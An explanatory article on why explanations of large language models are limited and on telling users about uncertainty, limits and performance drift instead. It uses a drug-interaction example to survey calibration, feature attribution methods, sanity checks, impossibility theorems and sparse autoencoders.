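# The limits of explaining advanced AI, and telling users about uncertainty, limits and drift instead

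## What AI explanations are for and what has been proposed in their place

Explainable AI is a research field that tries to explain why an AI system produced an output, or how the system behaves in general. Ehsan and Riedl recall in *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) that the field first aimed to open the "black box" by looking inside a system, seeing what it was doing and why, and checking whether it was doing it correctly. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, have made this much harder. Some researchers therefore propose supplementing or replacing explanations with information about how likely an answer is to be wrong, what the system cannot do, and when its performance has changed.

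A patient who takes verapamil, a medicine that lowers blood pressure, might ask a chatbot whether she can also take Paxlovid, an antiviral pill for Covid-19 that her doctor has just prescribed. In a study covered by MedCity News (2023), ChatGPT told researchers that the two drugs do not interact, when in fact the combination can lower blood pressure too far. ChatGPT accurately answered only 10 of the team's 39 questions about medicines, according to Fox Business' *Study finds ChatGPT provided inaccurate answers to medication questions*.

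More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT healthcare questions, by OpenAI's own count in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), and newer systems do well on some questions about medicines. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* reports mean accuracies of 92.7% for Microsoft's Copilot and 97.6% for Google's Gemini on patients' questions about 20 cancer drugs. Newer systems appear to do worse on drug interactions. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients in September 2025 and asked for serious interactions only. GPT-5 produced 726 alerts, 349 of them for pairs that UpToDate, a reference database for clinicians, lists as not interacting. It also missed 25 interactions that the database puts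 in its second most serious class. If UpToDate is right, which the researchers do not assume, GPT-5's bigger problem was false alarms, whereas the error in 2023 was false reassurance. Users have no easy way to know whether their question is a kind that the system handles well.

### What the patient could learn

Suppose the chatbot again answers that there is no interaction. An explanation would give her the reason the system produced that answer. It might show, for instance, that the word "Paxlovid" had almost no influence on the reply, so she would have got the same sentence about nearly any antiviral. A chatbot will also readily add a paragraph on how the liver breaks the two drugs down, which is easy to mistake for an explanation of its answer. That paragraph may be sound pharmacology, but it describes the medicines, and it explains the answer only if those considerations actually produced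 it.

A confidence estimate doesn't explain an answer, but it tells a user how likely the answer is to be right. For example, a user might learn that about seven in ten answers given with the same confidence are right, decide that is not good enough, and call a pharmacist. Chatbots seldom volunteer such estimates. Researchers asked five chatbots health questions for a study in *BMJ Open*, and about half of the answers were problematic, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI chatbots give misleading medical advice 50% of the time, study finds*. Yet the chatbots often sounded certain, and they refused to answer only twice.

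A statement of limits describes the system as a whole. In *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report figures that could support such a statement. They hid one interacting pair in each of 250 lists of four to six drugs, and the three models they tested found it in 68.6% to 80.0% of cases. The models were small or old even then, so the figures should not be applied to current chatbots. Still, a patient with six prescriptions can use a statement like "this system misses the dangerous pair in at least one list in five".

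Users could also be told about performance drift, a change over time in how well a system does its task. A company can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Ceylan and colleagues kept their instructions and settings the same for two weeks but still could not establish whether OpenAI had altered the model during that time. A patient who got good advice in spring is even less able to tell whether the model has changed since. She would learn from a notice of changed performance that her earlier good experience no longer counts for much.

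### Why the weights are not a rulebook

A language model is a program that predicts text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer recomputes every list, drawing on the lists for other tokens, so that the numbers for "Paxlovid" come to reflect that the question is about combining it with verapamil. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they differ from one input to the next. The numbers that determine how the model computes them are called parameters, or weights. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. After the last layer, the model has a probability for every possible next token. The software picks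 one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

A simple model's numbers can serve as its explanation. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) gives linear regression as an example of a directly transparent model. The prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, such as risk = 0.3 × dose + 0.1 × age, so anyone can see how much another unit of the drug adds. An interaction database is readable in a different way, because a pharmacist can look up the entry for verapamil and Paxlovid and correct it. A language model has no such entry. Whatever it has learned about the pair is spread across many weights that also help produce text about unrelated subjects.

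Ehsan and Riedl write that the well-known commercial models have hundreds of billions of parameters and run on company servers, where outsiders cannot inspect weights or activations. Access would not help the patient much anyway. The raw values mean nothing to most people, and a layperson could not act even on a tidied-up finding, such as which inputs activate neuron 2142, though an engineer might get much more out of it.

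### Who wants an explanation

Developers at the chatbot company want to know why the model got the verapamil question wrong so they can fix it in the next version. A technical account of the internal computation may be what they need. Auditors, who include regulators and hospital review boards, want to know how often errors occur across thousands of answers and whether they affect some patients more than others. People affected by a decision may never use the system themselves. If a doctor consults the chatbot and then withholds Paxlovid, the patient may want grounds for contesting that decision, or may want to know what would have to change for the decision to be different.

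Users must decide whether to act on a single answer. Ehsan and Riedl think users need some indication of whether a language model is likely to answer their particular question reliably. When the two asked ChatGPT to summarise one of their own papers, for example, it invented authors, which they spotted at once. It also described a framework with three dimensions instead of the paper's two, an error one of them nearly missed even though the work was his own.

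The people who make explanations do not always have these audiences in mind. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Enhancing trust was a goal for 58.8% of them, debugging for 52.9% and regulatory compliance for 8.8%. Enhancing trust regardless of the system is a strange goal, since more trust in ChatGPT in 2023 would have harmed the verapamil patient. She needs appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

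### Explanation, interpretability and transparency

Interpretability is the study of what a model has learned and how it computes its outputs. It can succeed without giving anyone an explanation, since a map of a model's internals may advance the science without helping a patient. Moshkovitz and colleagues also distinguish interpretable models, whose decision logic is explicit by design and small enough for a person to follow, from post-hoc explanation, which is applied after training to models that lack those properties. They write that nobody yet knows how to build a large language model with explicit logic that a person could follow, so post-hoc methods are often the only ones available.

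Transparency is broader than explainability or interpretability, and includes published code and details of the training data. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) warns against reducing it to either one, and treats it as relative to the recipient, whose role and tools determine which information is useful.

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes, and plausible to the degree that it convinces the reader. A study in *The Lancet Digital Health* shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Researchers gave 12 models 33 clinical cases written by physicians, with or without a clearly labelled drug advertisement just before the case. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the ad and 47.6% with it. The ad caused the difference, since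 nothing else in the input had changed. Yet only 29.9% of a subset of free-text answers mentioned the ad, and the study's first author was struck by how reasonable the answers often looked.

HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026) reports that in four combinations of a model and a case, the choice of the advertised drug rose from 0% to 100% when the ad was present. In those combinations, an explanation that listed only clinical reasons would be a false account of the output, even if each reason was sensible. In other cases, failing to mention the ad does not prove that an answer is unfaithful, because the model might have named the same drug anyway.

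### Uncertainty as a form of transparency

Even if a faithful explanation shows the patient that the model relied heavily on the word "antiviral", she still has to work out whether a model that relies on that word tends to be right. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*. They define transparency as giving people relevant information about how a model works. Researchers had mostly treated explanation as a stand-in for information about a model's behaviour. Yet a person can understand the reasons for a prediction and still be unable to judge whether it is wrong, or whether the model lacks the knowledge the task requires. An estimate of uncertainty is directly relevant to both questions, and Bhatt and colleagues conclude that it should count as transparency in its own right.

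Their running example is a tool for diagnosing breast cancer, and they divide its uncertainty by source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise, such as an unreliable medical test, and more data of the same kind will not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. For example, a model trained on few young patients has little basis for diagnosing the next one, and more data on young patients would help. Auditors are particularly interested in epistemic uncertainty because a high value for one group suggests that the group was missing from the training data.

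The practical case is clearest with numbers. Decision theory has a rule for acting under uncertainty, which is to weigh the cost of each outcome by its probability and take the action with the lowest expected cost. For a yes-or-no outcome *y*, an input *x* and a cost *L* for each action *a*, the best action is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_y L(a \mid y)\, p(y \mid x)$$

Bhatt and colleagues suppose that missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If the same ratio applies to the medicines, taking two drugs that interact is 100 times as bad as a needless call to the pharmacist. If *p* is the probability of an interaction, the expected harm is 100*p* from taking the drugs and 1 − *p* from calling. Calling is therefore better when *p* exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. The patient can follow this rule without any explanation of the model, but she needs *p* to be accurate.

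This is why they insist on calibration, which means that a system's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. An overconfident system that puts the risk of an interaction at 0.5% when it is really 5% could lead a user to take both tablets. An underconfident one leads to too many calls to the pharmacist. Calibration is not enough by itself. If one in ten of the drug pairs people ask about interacts, a system that answers every question with "10% chance of an interaction" is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it doesn't distinguish the pairs that interact from those that don't.

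People also misread probabilities. Bhatt and colleagues cite a survey in which 20% of German and American participants could not say which of 1%, 5% and 10% was the biggest risk. In another study they cite, readers of the UN climate panel's report took "very likely" to mean around 60%, when the panel meant more than 90%.

This argument is harder to apply to chatbots. Its main example is a classifier, a model that chooses among a few fixed outcomes and can output a probability for the outcome in question, such as whether a patient has cancer. A language model's built-in probabilities are for the next token, not for whether a sentence such as "these drugs do not interact" is true, and the model can assign a high probability to every word of a false sentence. The idea has still carried over to language models. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large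 Language Models* (2025) treats errors that reach users without clear signals of uncertainty as a lack of transparency.

Whether uncertainty should join explanation or replace it is less settled. Bhatt and colleagues call uncertainty "complementary" in their abstract and an "alternative" in their introduction. Their argument doesn't require dropping explanation, and they welcome methods that identify which inputs make a model uncertain. Others would go further and replace explanation with validation. There is some evidence for keeping both explanation and uncertainty. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) argues that a number alone is hard to act on because it doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. It cites fact-checking research in which people judged an explanation of the model's uncertainty more helpful than a verdict and a number alone, though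 people may find an explanation helpful without making better decisions.

### Two tests

The same two tests apply to explanations, confidence estimates and warnings about an AI system: whether the information is true, and whether people make better decisions with it. To be true, an explanation has to be faithful, a confidence estimate has to be calibrated, a statement of limits has to match the errors the system makes in use, and a notice of drift has to correspond to a real change. To test whether the information improves decisions, researchers give it to one group of people but not another, and count how often each group accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones.

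An explanation can be true and still fail to help the user, just as a correct answer can. In a study in *Nature Medicine*, which tested answers rather than explanations, three chatbots from 2024, working alone, identified the medical condition in 94.9% of test cases, according to The News International's *Is AI reliable for health advice?*. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people who used chatbots to work out the condition succeeded about 35% of the time, compared with more than 40% for those who used Google. The chatbot users tended to provide too little information and sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis.

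Machine-learning researchers have examined whether explanations are faithful to the model far more often than whether they help people make decisions. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to read 617 papers on explanation from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 56% as claiming to evaluate faithfulness and 11% as including a study with users. These figures are rough, since a manual check of 25 readings agreed with the model 88% of the time. They also leave out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people, 23.5% of whom had either not evaluated faithfulness or simply assumed it.

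## Explaining an output by scoring its inputs

Feature attribution methods give each part of an input, such as a word in a question or a pixel in a photograph, a score for its influence on the output. Practitioners use them more than any other kind of explanation. Of the 34 people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 70.6% had used one, and together they named 16 techniques. Nearly all such techniques either change the input and record how the output changes, or use calculus to estimate how the output would change if the input changed slightly.

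### Deleting words: LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. To explain a text classifier's output, LIME makes thousands of copies of the text with random words missing and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, with one weight per word, so that adding up the weights of the words in a copy roughly reproduces the classifier's output. Copies that keep most of the original text count for more in the fit. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

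$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the classifier, *z* is a copy, *z′* records which words the copy kept, and π measures how close the copy is to the original text *x*. The term Ω penalises complexity, which for text means limiting the number of words in the explanation. Each word's score is its weight in *g*.

LIME doesn't use the classifier's internals, so it works on any classifier. Its weakness is that it approximates the classifier with a weighted sum. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no weighted sum will match a classifier that behaves erratically even near the original text. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits the copies and showing that figure to the user. The fit also depends on which copies LIME happens to draw, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that this makes LIME's explanations uncertain.

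### Following the slope: gradients

A gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each input number. For an image classifier, it shows how much the score for "bird" would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so for text the software takes slopes with respect to the list of numbers that represents each token and combines them into one score per token. Gradients take little compute because a single backward pass through the network yields all the slopes.

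They can also miss the obvious. A model that is already 99% sure of its answer barely reacts to a small change in the very evidence that convinced it. Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline input, such as a black image, and moving gradually to the real one while adding up the slopes:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + t\,(x - b)\bigr)\,dt$$

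In this formula, φ<sub>*i*</sub> is the score of input number *i*, *b* is the baseline, *f* is the model's output, and *t* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The scores add up to the output for the real input minus the output for the baseline.

### Sharing out the credit: Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017) based the attribution method SHAP on them in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treating the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff.

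Suppose the chatbot from the verapamil example gives a warning with probability 0.10 when the question names neither drug, 0.40 when it names only Paxlovid, 0.20 when it names only verapamil, and 0.80 when it names both. How much Paxlovid adds to the probability depends on whether the question already names verapamil, so the Shapley value averages Paxlovid's contribution over both orders of adding the drugs.

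| Order | Paxlovid adds | Verapamil adds |
|---|---|---|
| Paxlovid first | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 |
| Verapamil first | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The two scores sum to 0.70, which is exactly the rise from 0.10 to 0.80. For any set of features *F*, the score of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

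where *f*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* are present, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that explain an output by adding up feature scores, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores plus a base value equal the model's output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME with its usual settings violates the first or the third.

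Even so, the scores don't show how much of the increase comes from the combination of drugs, which is what the patient most wants to know. On their own, the drugs raise the probability by 0.30 and 0.10, and another 0.30 appears only when the question mentions both. The Shapley calculation splits that 0.30 evenly between them. A chatbot with outputs of 0.10 for neither drug, 0.55 for the first alone, 0.35 for the second alone and 0.80 for both would get the same two scores, although mentioning the drugs together raises its output only by the sum of their separate increases.

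### Thousands of tokens

The two-drug example took four runs of the model, one for every combination of present and absent features. With *n* features there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, so 20 words need about a million runs, and the number of runs for a 2,000-token prompt has more than 600 digits.

Software therefore estimates the scores from a sample of combinations. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP recovers Shapley values from a LIME-style fit with specially chosen weights, and needs fewer runs than earlier sampling methods for similar accuracy. According to Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreto*, a software library for explaining language models, attribution typically takes 10 to 100 runs or 5 to 20 gradient computations. A long prompt can need far more runs, since deleting each of 2,000 tokens once would take 2,000. Scoring whole sentences or passages takes fewer runs,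 but tells the user only which passage mattered, not which words in it. Gradients can score every token, but they use slopes instead of measuring what happens when tokens are actually deleted.

Deleting a word from text raises another problem, because the model still needs some input in its place. Lundberg and Lee fill the gap with averages over other data, but there is no average word. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, write that it is unclear how to choose a substitute when the method is applied to language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that text with gaps is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's output may reveal little about how it handles normal text. It also criticizes gradients, because the slope at one point may not match the effect of the larger changes people care about. It proposes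 training models on masked text so that deletions are familiar to them, but this doesn't help with models already in use.

### Saliency maps and random weights

A saliency map highlights the pixels with high attribution scores. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the model has learned. They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a classifier trained on photographs, with random numbers, one layer after another starting from the output. A map that reflects learning should degrade as more layers are randomized. Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which highlights regions using the last convolutional layer, did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized.

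The team also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit for a network trained this way. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. When the researchers randomised the photo classifier, the outline of a bird remained visible in the map after several layers, but the pattern of positive and negative scores was scrambled almost at once. The method multiplies slopes by the input, so parts of the input image stay visible in the map. An edge detector, which uses no model, produces very similar images, and people who judge a map by eye can easily mistake one for the other.

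Later work narrowed the criticism. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the task. Its experiments used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. In the image experiments of *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that leaves the gradient unaltered during backpropagation produced different maps when the weights were randomised. The failures reported in 2018 are therefore limited to particular methods, and perhaps to particular images. Passing does not show that a map is correct, since a map can change with the weights and still be wrong.

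### When methods disagree

Two attribution methods may explain the same output differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

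Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets: LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. One network used seven facts about each defendant to classify their risk of reoffending as high or low. For some defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings of those facts. The methods agreed even less on a classifier of news topics. For most pairs, fewer than one in ten of each method's top 11 words held the same rank in both lists. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored patches of a photograph, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

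When the team showed conflicting explanations to researchers and data scientists, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or admitted they had no way to choose. The most common favourite was Kernel SHAP.

Some of this disagreement is less alarming than it looks, because the methods measure different things. A gradient measures how steeply the output changes as a feature changes, while gradient times input measures how much the feature's present value contributes. In the reoffending data, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs agreed little with each other. This distinction helps only users who know which quantity they need. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes the more practical step of training the model itself so that explanation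 methods agree about it, to a degree the developer sets. Users would then not have to choose between methods, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

People often read a score as a prediction of what would happen if the input changed. In one study of clinical trials, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such readings can be no better than guessing.

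Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the output for this input and the average output over a baseline μ:

$$\sum_j \Phi(f,\mu,x)_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu} f(X)$$

A scoring method is linear if, for any model that adds up functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on that feature's function and baseline values.

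The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that features vary continuously around the input and some baseline values lie outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. The second is that the class of possible models includes ones that combine the behaviour in question inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, which is true of ordinary neural networks.

Suppose a loan applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help. Take a model in which it would. The score for income depends partly on how the model treats incomes far from the applicant's, so a mathematician can bend the model out there until the score takes any value at all, without touching its behaviour near the applicant. The same trick works on a model in which a higher income would hurt. The two models now have identical scores, and the applicant, who sees only the score, cannot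 tell them apart. For any rule that turns scores into a verdict, it follows that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the rule's worst-case chance of detecting the behaviour the applicant is testing for, and specificity is its worst-case chance of correctly reporting that the behaviour is absent. A coin flip achieves the same trade-off between the two.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theory leaves open whether real training produces models as contrived as this worst case, so they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets to check. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing at whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to it. LIME and plain gradients, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

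The theorem does not cover linear models, and Shapley values still work for their original purpose of dividing up an output. In the two-drug example, 0.45 is a correct share for Paxlovid but a poor forecast of what happens when Paxlovid is removed from the question, which would lower the probability of a warning by 0.60. The result also does not transfer directly to a word that is either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete inputs, but only those with more than a few possible values.

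They advise deciding on the question first and then querying the model repeatedly. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of the classifiers that react to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. The patient's question needs fewer runs. She can replace "Paxlovid" with the name of another antiviral, ask again a few times, and see whether the answer changes.

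### Long answers and reasoning

The experiments of 2018 and 2022 used classifiers, which produce one output per input. A chatbot's answer may run to hundreds of tokens, each of them a separate prediction, so someone has to decide what the scores are meant to explain. Poché and colleagues let the user select a single output token. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) scores the whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

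$$\mathrm{SLP}(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The model's own words complicate this further, since each one becomes input for the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that has written "Le chien est" and is about to write "noir". The first three words help determine the fourth, but they are also part of the output that a user may want explained. The same attribution method gives different scores depending on whether the user treats those words as input or output, and software often leaves that choice unstated.

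Scoring inputs matters most for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought, or reasoning text, before they answer. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that earlier methods connected each output token directly to the prompt and ignored how generated tokens influence one another. Their method records how much each token depends on the prompt and on everything generated before it, then adds up influence along the paths between them. It improved measured faithfulness by up to 40% on average. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, present a method that divides the reasoning into units. The number of runs it needs grows only in proportion to the number of units, and its scores were more faithful than those of the alternatives on five datasets and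 four reasoning models.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few sentences in a model's reasoning have an outsized influence on the reasoning that follows, typically those in which the model makes a plan or goes back on an earlier step.

Scoring long inputs is also becoming more manageable. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method whose extra memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text, and whose scores show whether each token supports or opposes the response. In tests of finding a relevant passage hidden in a long text, the method recovered 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points more of the relevant material than FlashTrace, a rival method. It also had the best faithfulness scores on most of the retrieval and reasoning tasks, though for only one model with standard attention.

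Developers have measured these gains on their own methods, often by deleting high-scoring text and seeing how much the output changes. This kind of test is unreliable. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that its deletion tests on biographies had limited power, because a model can write plausible text from memory after the relevant sentence is removed. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that "soft" tests, which blur the input according to the scores, are unfair. Methods with different average scores keep different amounts of information, so the comparison partly reflects how much was kept. The paper proposes holding that amount constant.

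Attribution methods can also have biases unrelated to the model. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested them in a controlled setting where neither particular words nor their positions carried information about the right label, and found that the methods still gave certain words and positions higher scores.

One test from October 2026 scored features inside the model instead of its inputs. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features, each meant to be readable. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 of these features, then changed them and measured the effects. With a linear classifier, SHAP's scores correlated at 0.256 with the size of the effects. Their correlation with direction, meaning whether a feature pushed the output up or down, was −0.054,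 indistinguishable from zero. The classifier's own weights correlated with direction at 0.410. On this evidence, SHAP can roughly indicate which internal features matter, but users should not rely on the sign of its scores.

### Debugging small classifiers

Practitioners mostly like these methods despite the criticism. In a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, which covered explanation methods of every kind, 44.1% said the explanations had helped significantly and 32.4% said they had helped moderately. These ratings are slightly less convincing because 44.1% of respondents said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. More respondents had chosen a method because it was easy to implement (52.9%) than because rigorous research backed it (29.4%).

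The best evidence that these explanations help comes from small classifiers with a flaw that people can recognise once they see it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, accuracy was only 57.3%. Online workers with no background in machine learning then used LIME's explanations to mark words for removal. Three rounds of this produced classifiers that did much better on the web pages, and each sequence of rounds took just under 11 minutes in total.

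In another test, the team deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing them, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no comparison group, and the planted flaw was one that is easy to see in a picture.

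A fault that lies outside the input is harder to find by scoring inputs. Poché and colleagues describe a scenario in which a developer debugs an emotion classifier. Kernel SHAP highlights sensible words, but the predictions are wrong because two data sources numbered the emotions differently. The developer finds this only after switching to a method that analyses the model's internal concepts.

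## Extracting features and circuits from large models

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a model does between the prompt and the answer, which methods that score inputs leave out. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying the inner computations of neural networks and translating them into algorithms that people can understand, and compares this to reverse-engineering a compiled program. Researchers look for features, patterns of internal activity that each seem to stand for one concept, and for circuits, connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Most studies so far have dealt with only parts of this reverse-engineering.

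### Superposition

The simplest place to look for a feature is a neuron, one of the thousands of numbers that a layer computes for each token. If a neuron were active only when the text mentioned antiviral drugs, an engineer could use it to detect those mentions. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated subjects, so its value is little help in telling which of them is present.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons. It can do this if each feature is a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons, instead of a neuron of its own. Imagine a layer with only two neurons. It could reserve the first for "antiviral" and the second for "blood pressure", and then it would be full. It could also store three features as three arrows on a flat page, 120 degrees apart. Each neuron now takes part in at least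 two features, and an active feature lowers the readings for the other two by half its own strength. This interference does little harm as long as the three features seldom occur together. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leave room for a vast number of directions that are almost perpendicular and so barely interfere. In symbols, the list of *d* numbers for a token, *h*, is roughly a sum over *m* features:

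$$h \approx \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i\,\phi_i, \qquad m \gg d$$

Here φ<sub>*i*</sub> is the direction of feature *i*, and α<sub>*i*</sub> is its strength, which is zero for most features on any one token.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that nobody has established superposition in large language models. Neurons can respond to several subjects even in a network that has enough neurons for all its features. There is also good evidence that some concepts do not correspond to a single direction, though the methods below assume that enough of them do.

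### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few features, software can try to work backwards from many such sums to the features. A sparse autoencoder does this for one place in the model, such as the output of one layer. Engineers first run the model over a large body of text and record the list of numbers *h* at that place for every token. They then train a second, much simpler network in two parts. The encoder turns *h* into a longer list *z*, typically two to sixteen times as long, with one entry per candidate feature. The decoder tries to rebuild the original list from *z*:

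$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}}\,z$$

The function σ sets negative values to zero. Each column of *W*<sub>out</sub> is the direction of one feature, and the whole set of directions is known as a dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises differences between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second penalises activity in *z*, so the network learns to rebuild each list from a few features. For the token "Paxlovid" in the patient's question, the result might be 3.1 times a direction for antiviral medicines plus 1.8 times a direction for questions about combining drugs, with a remainder the dictionary doesn't capture.

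Engineers usually fix the length of every column at 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the entries of *z* and lengthening the columns, without using fewer features. The penalty also lowers a feature's value even when the feature is clearly present. A popular variant drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest entries of *z*, with *k* commonly between 32 and 150.

Engineers choose the size of the dictionary, so the number of features in it is not a property of the model. In a small dictionary, one feature may respond to "bank" in every sense. A larger dictionary may split that feature into "investment bank" and "river bank", which is an improvement, or into detectors for particular words, which may not be. Some features never activate, and in a poorly tuned autoencoder these dead features can make up 10% to 50% of the dictionary.

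By mid-2024, researchers were applying the method to models with billions of parameters. Anthropic trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained them on GPT-4. Both are commercial models, and neither company has published its model's size. According to Barez and colleagues, such dictionaries have recovered millions of features, many of them much easier to read than single neurons, and changing some of these features changes what the model does. Outsiders cannot repeat the work on those closed models. For models above 10 billion parameters, the main public dictionaries are Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, which cover Google's open Gemma models.

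### One answer, traced through Chinchilla

A dictionary lists the features present at one point in the model, while a circuit shows how the model got there and what it does next. Early circuit studies used small language models, such as the version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied the same techniques to Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many.

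The researchers chose multiple-choice questions because smaller models in the same family fail at them. With five worked examples in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter version picked the right letter 26% of the time, barely above chance, while the largest version got 68%. The small version's score rose to 32% when they graded the text of the answer instead of the letter. It seems to have had some of the knowledge but not the ability to connect an answer to its label.

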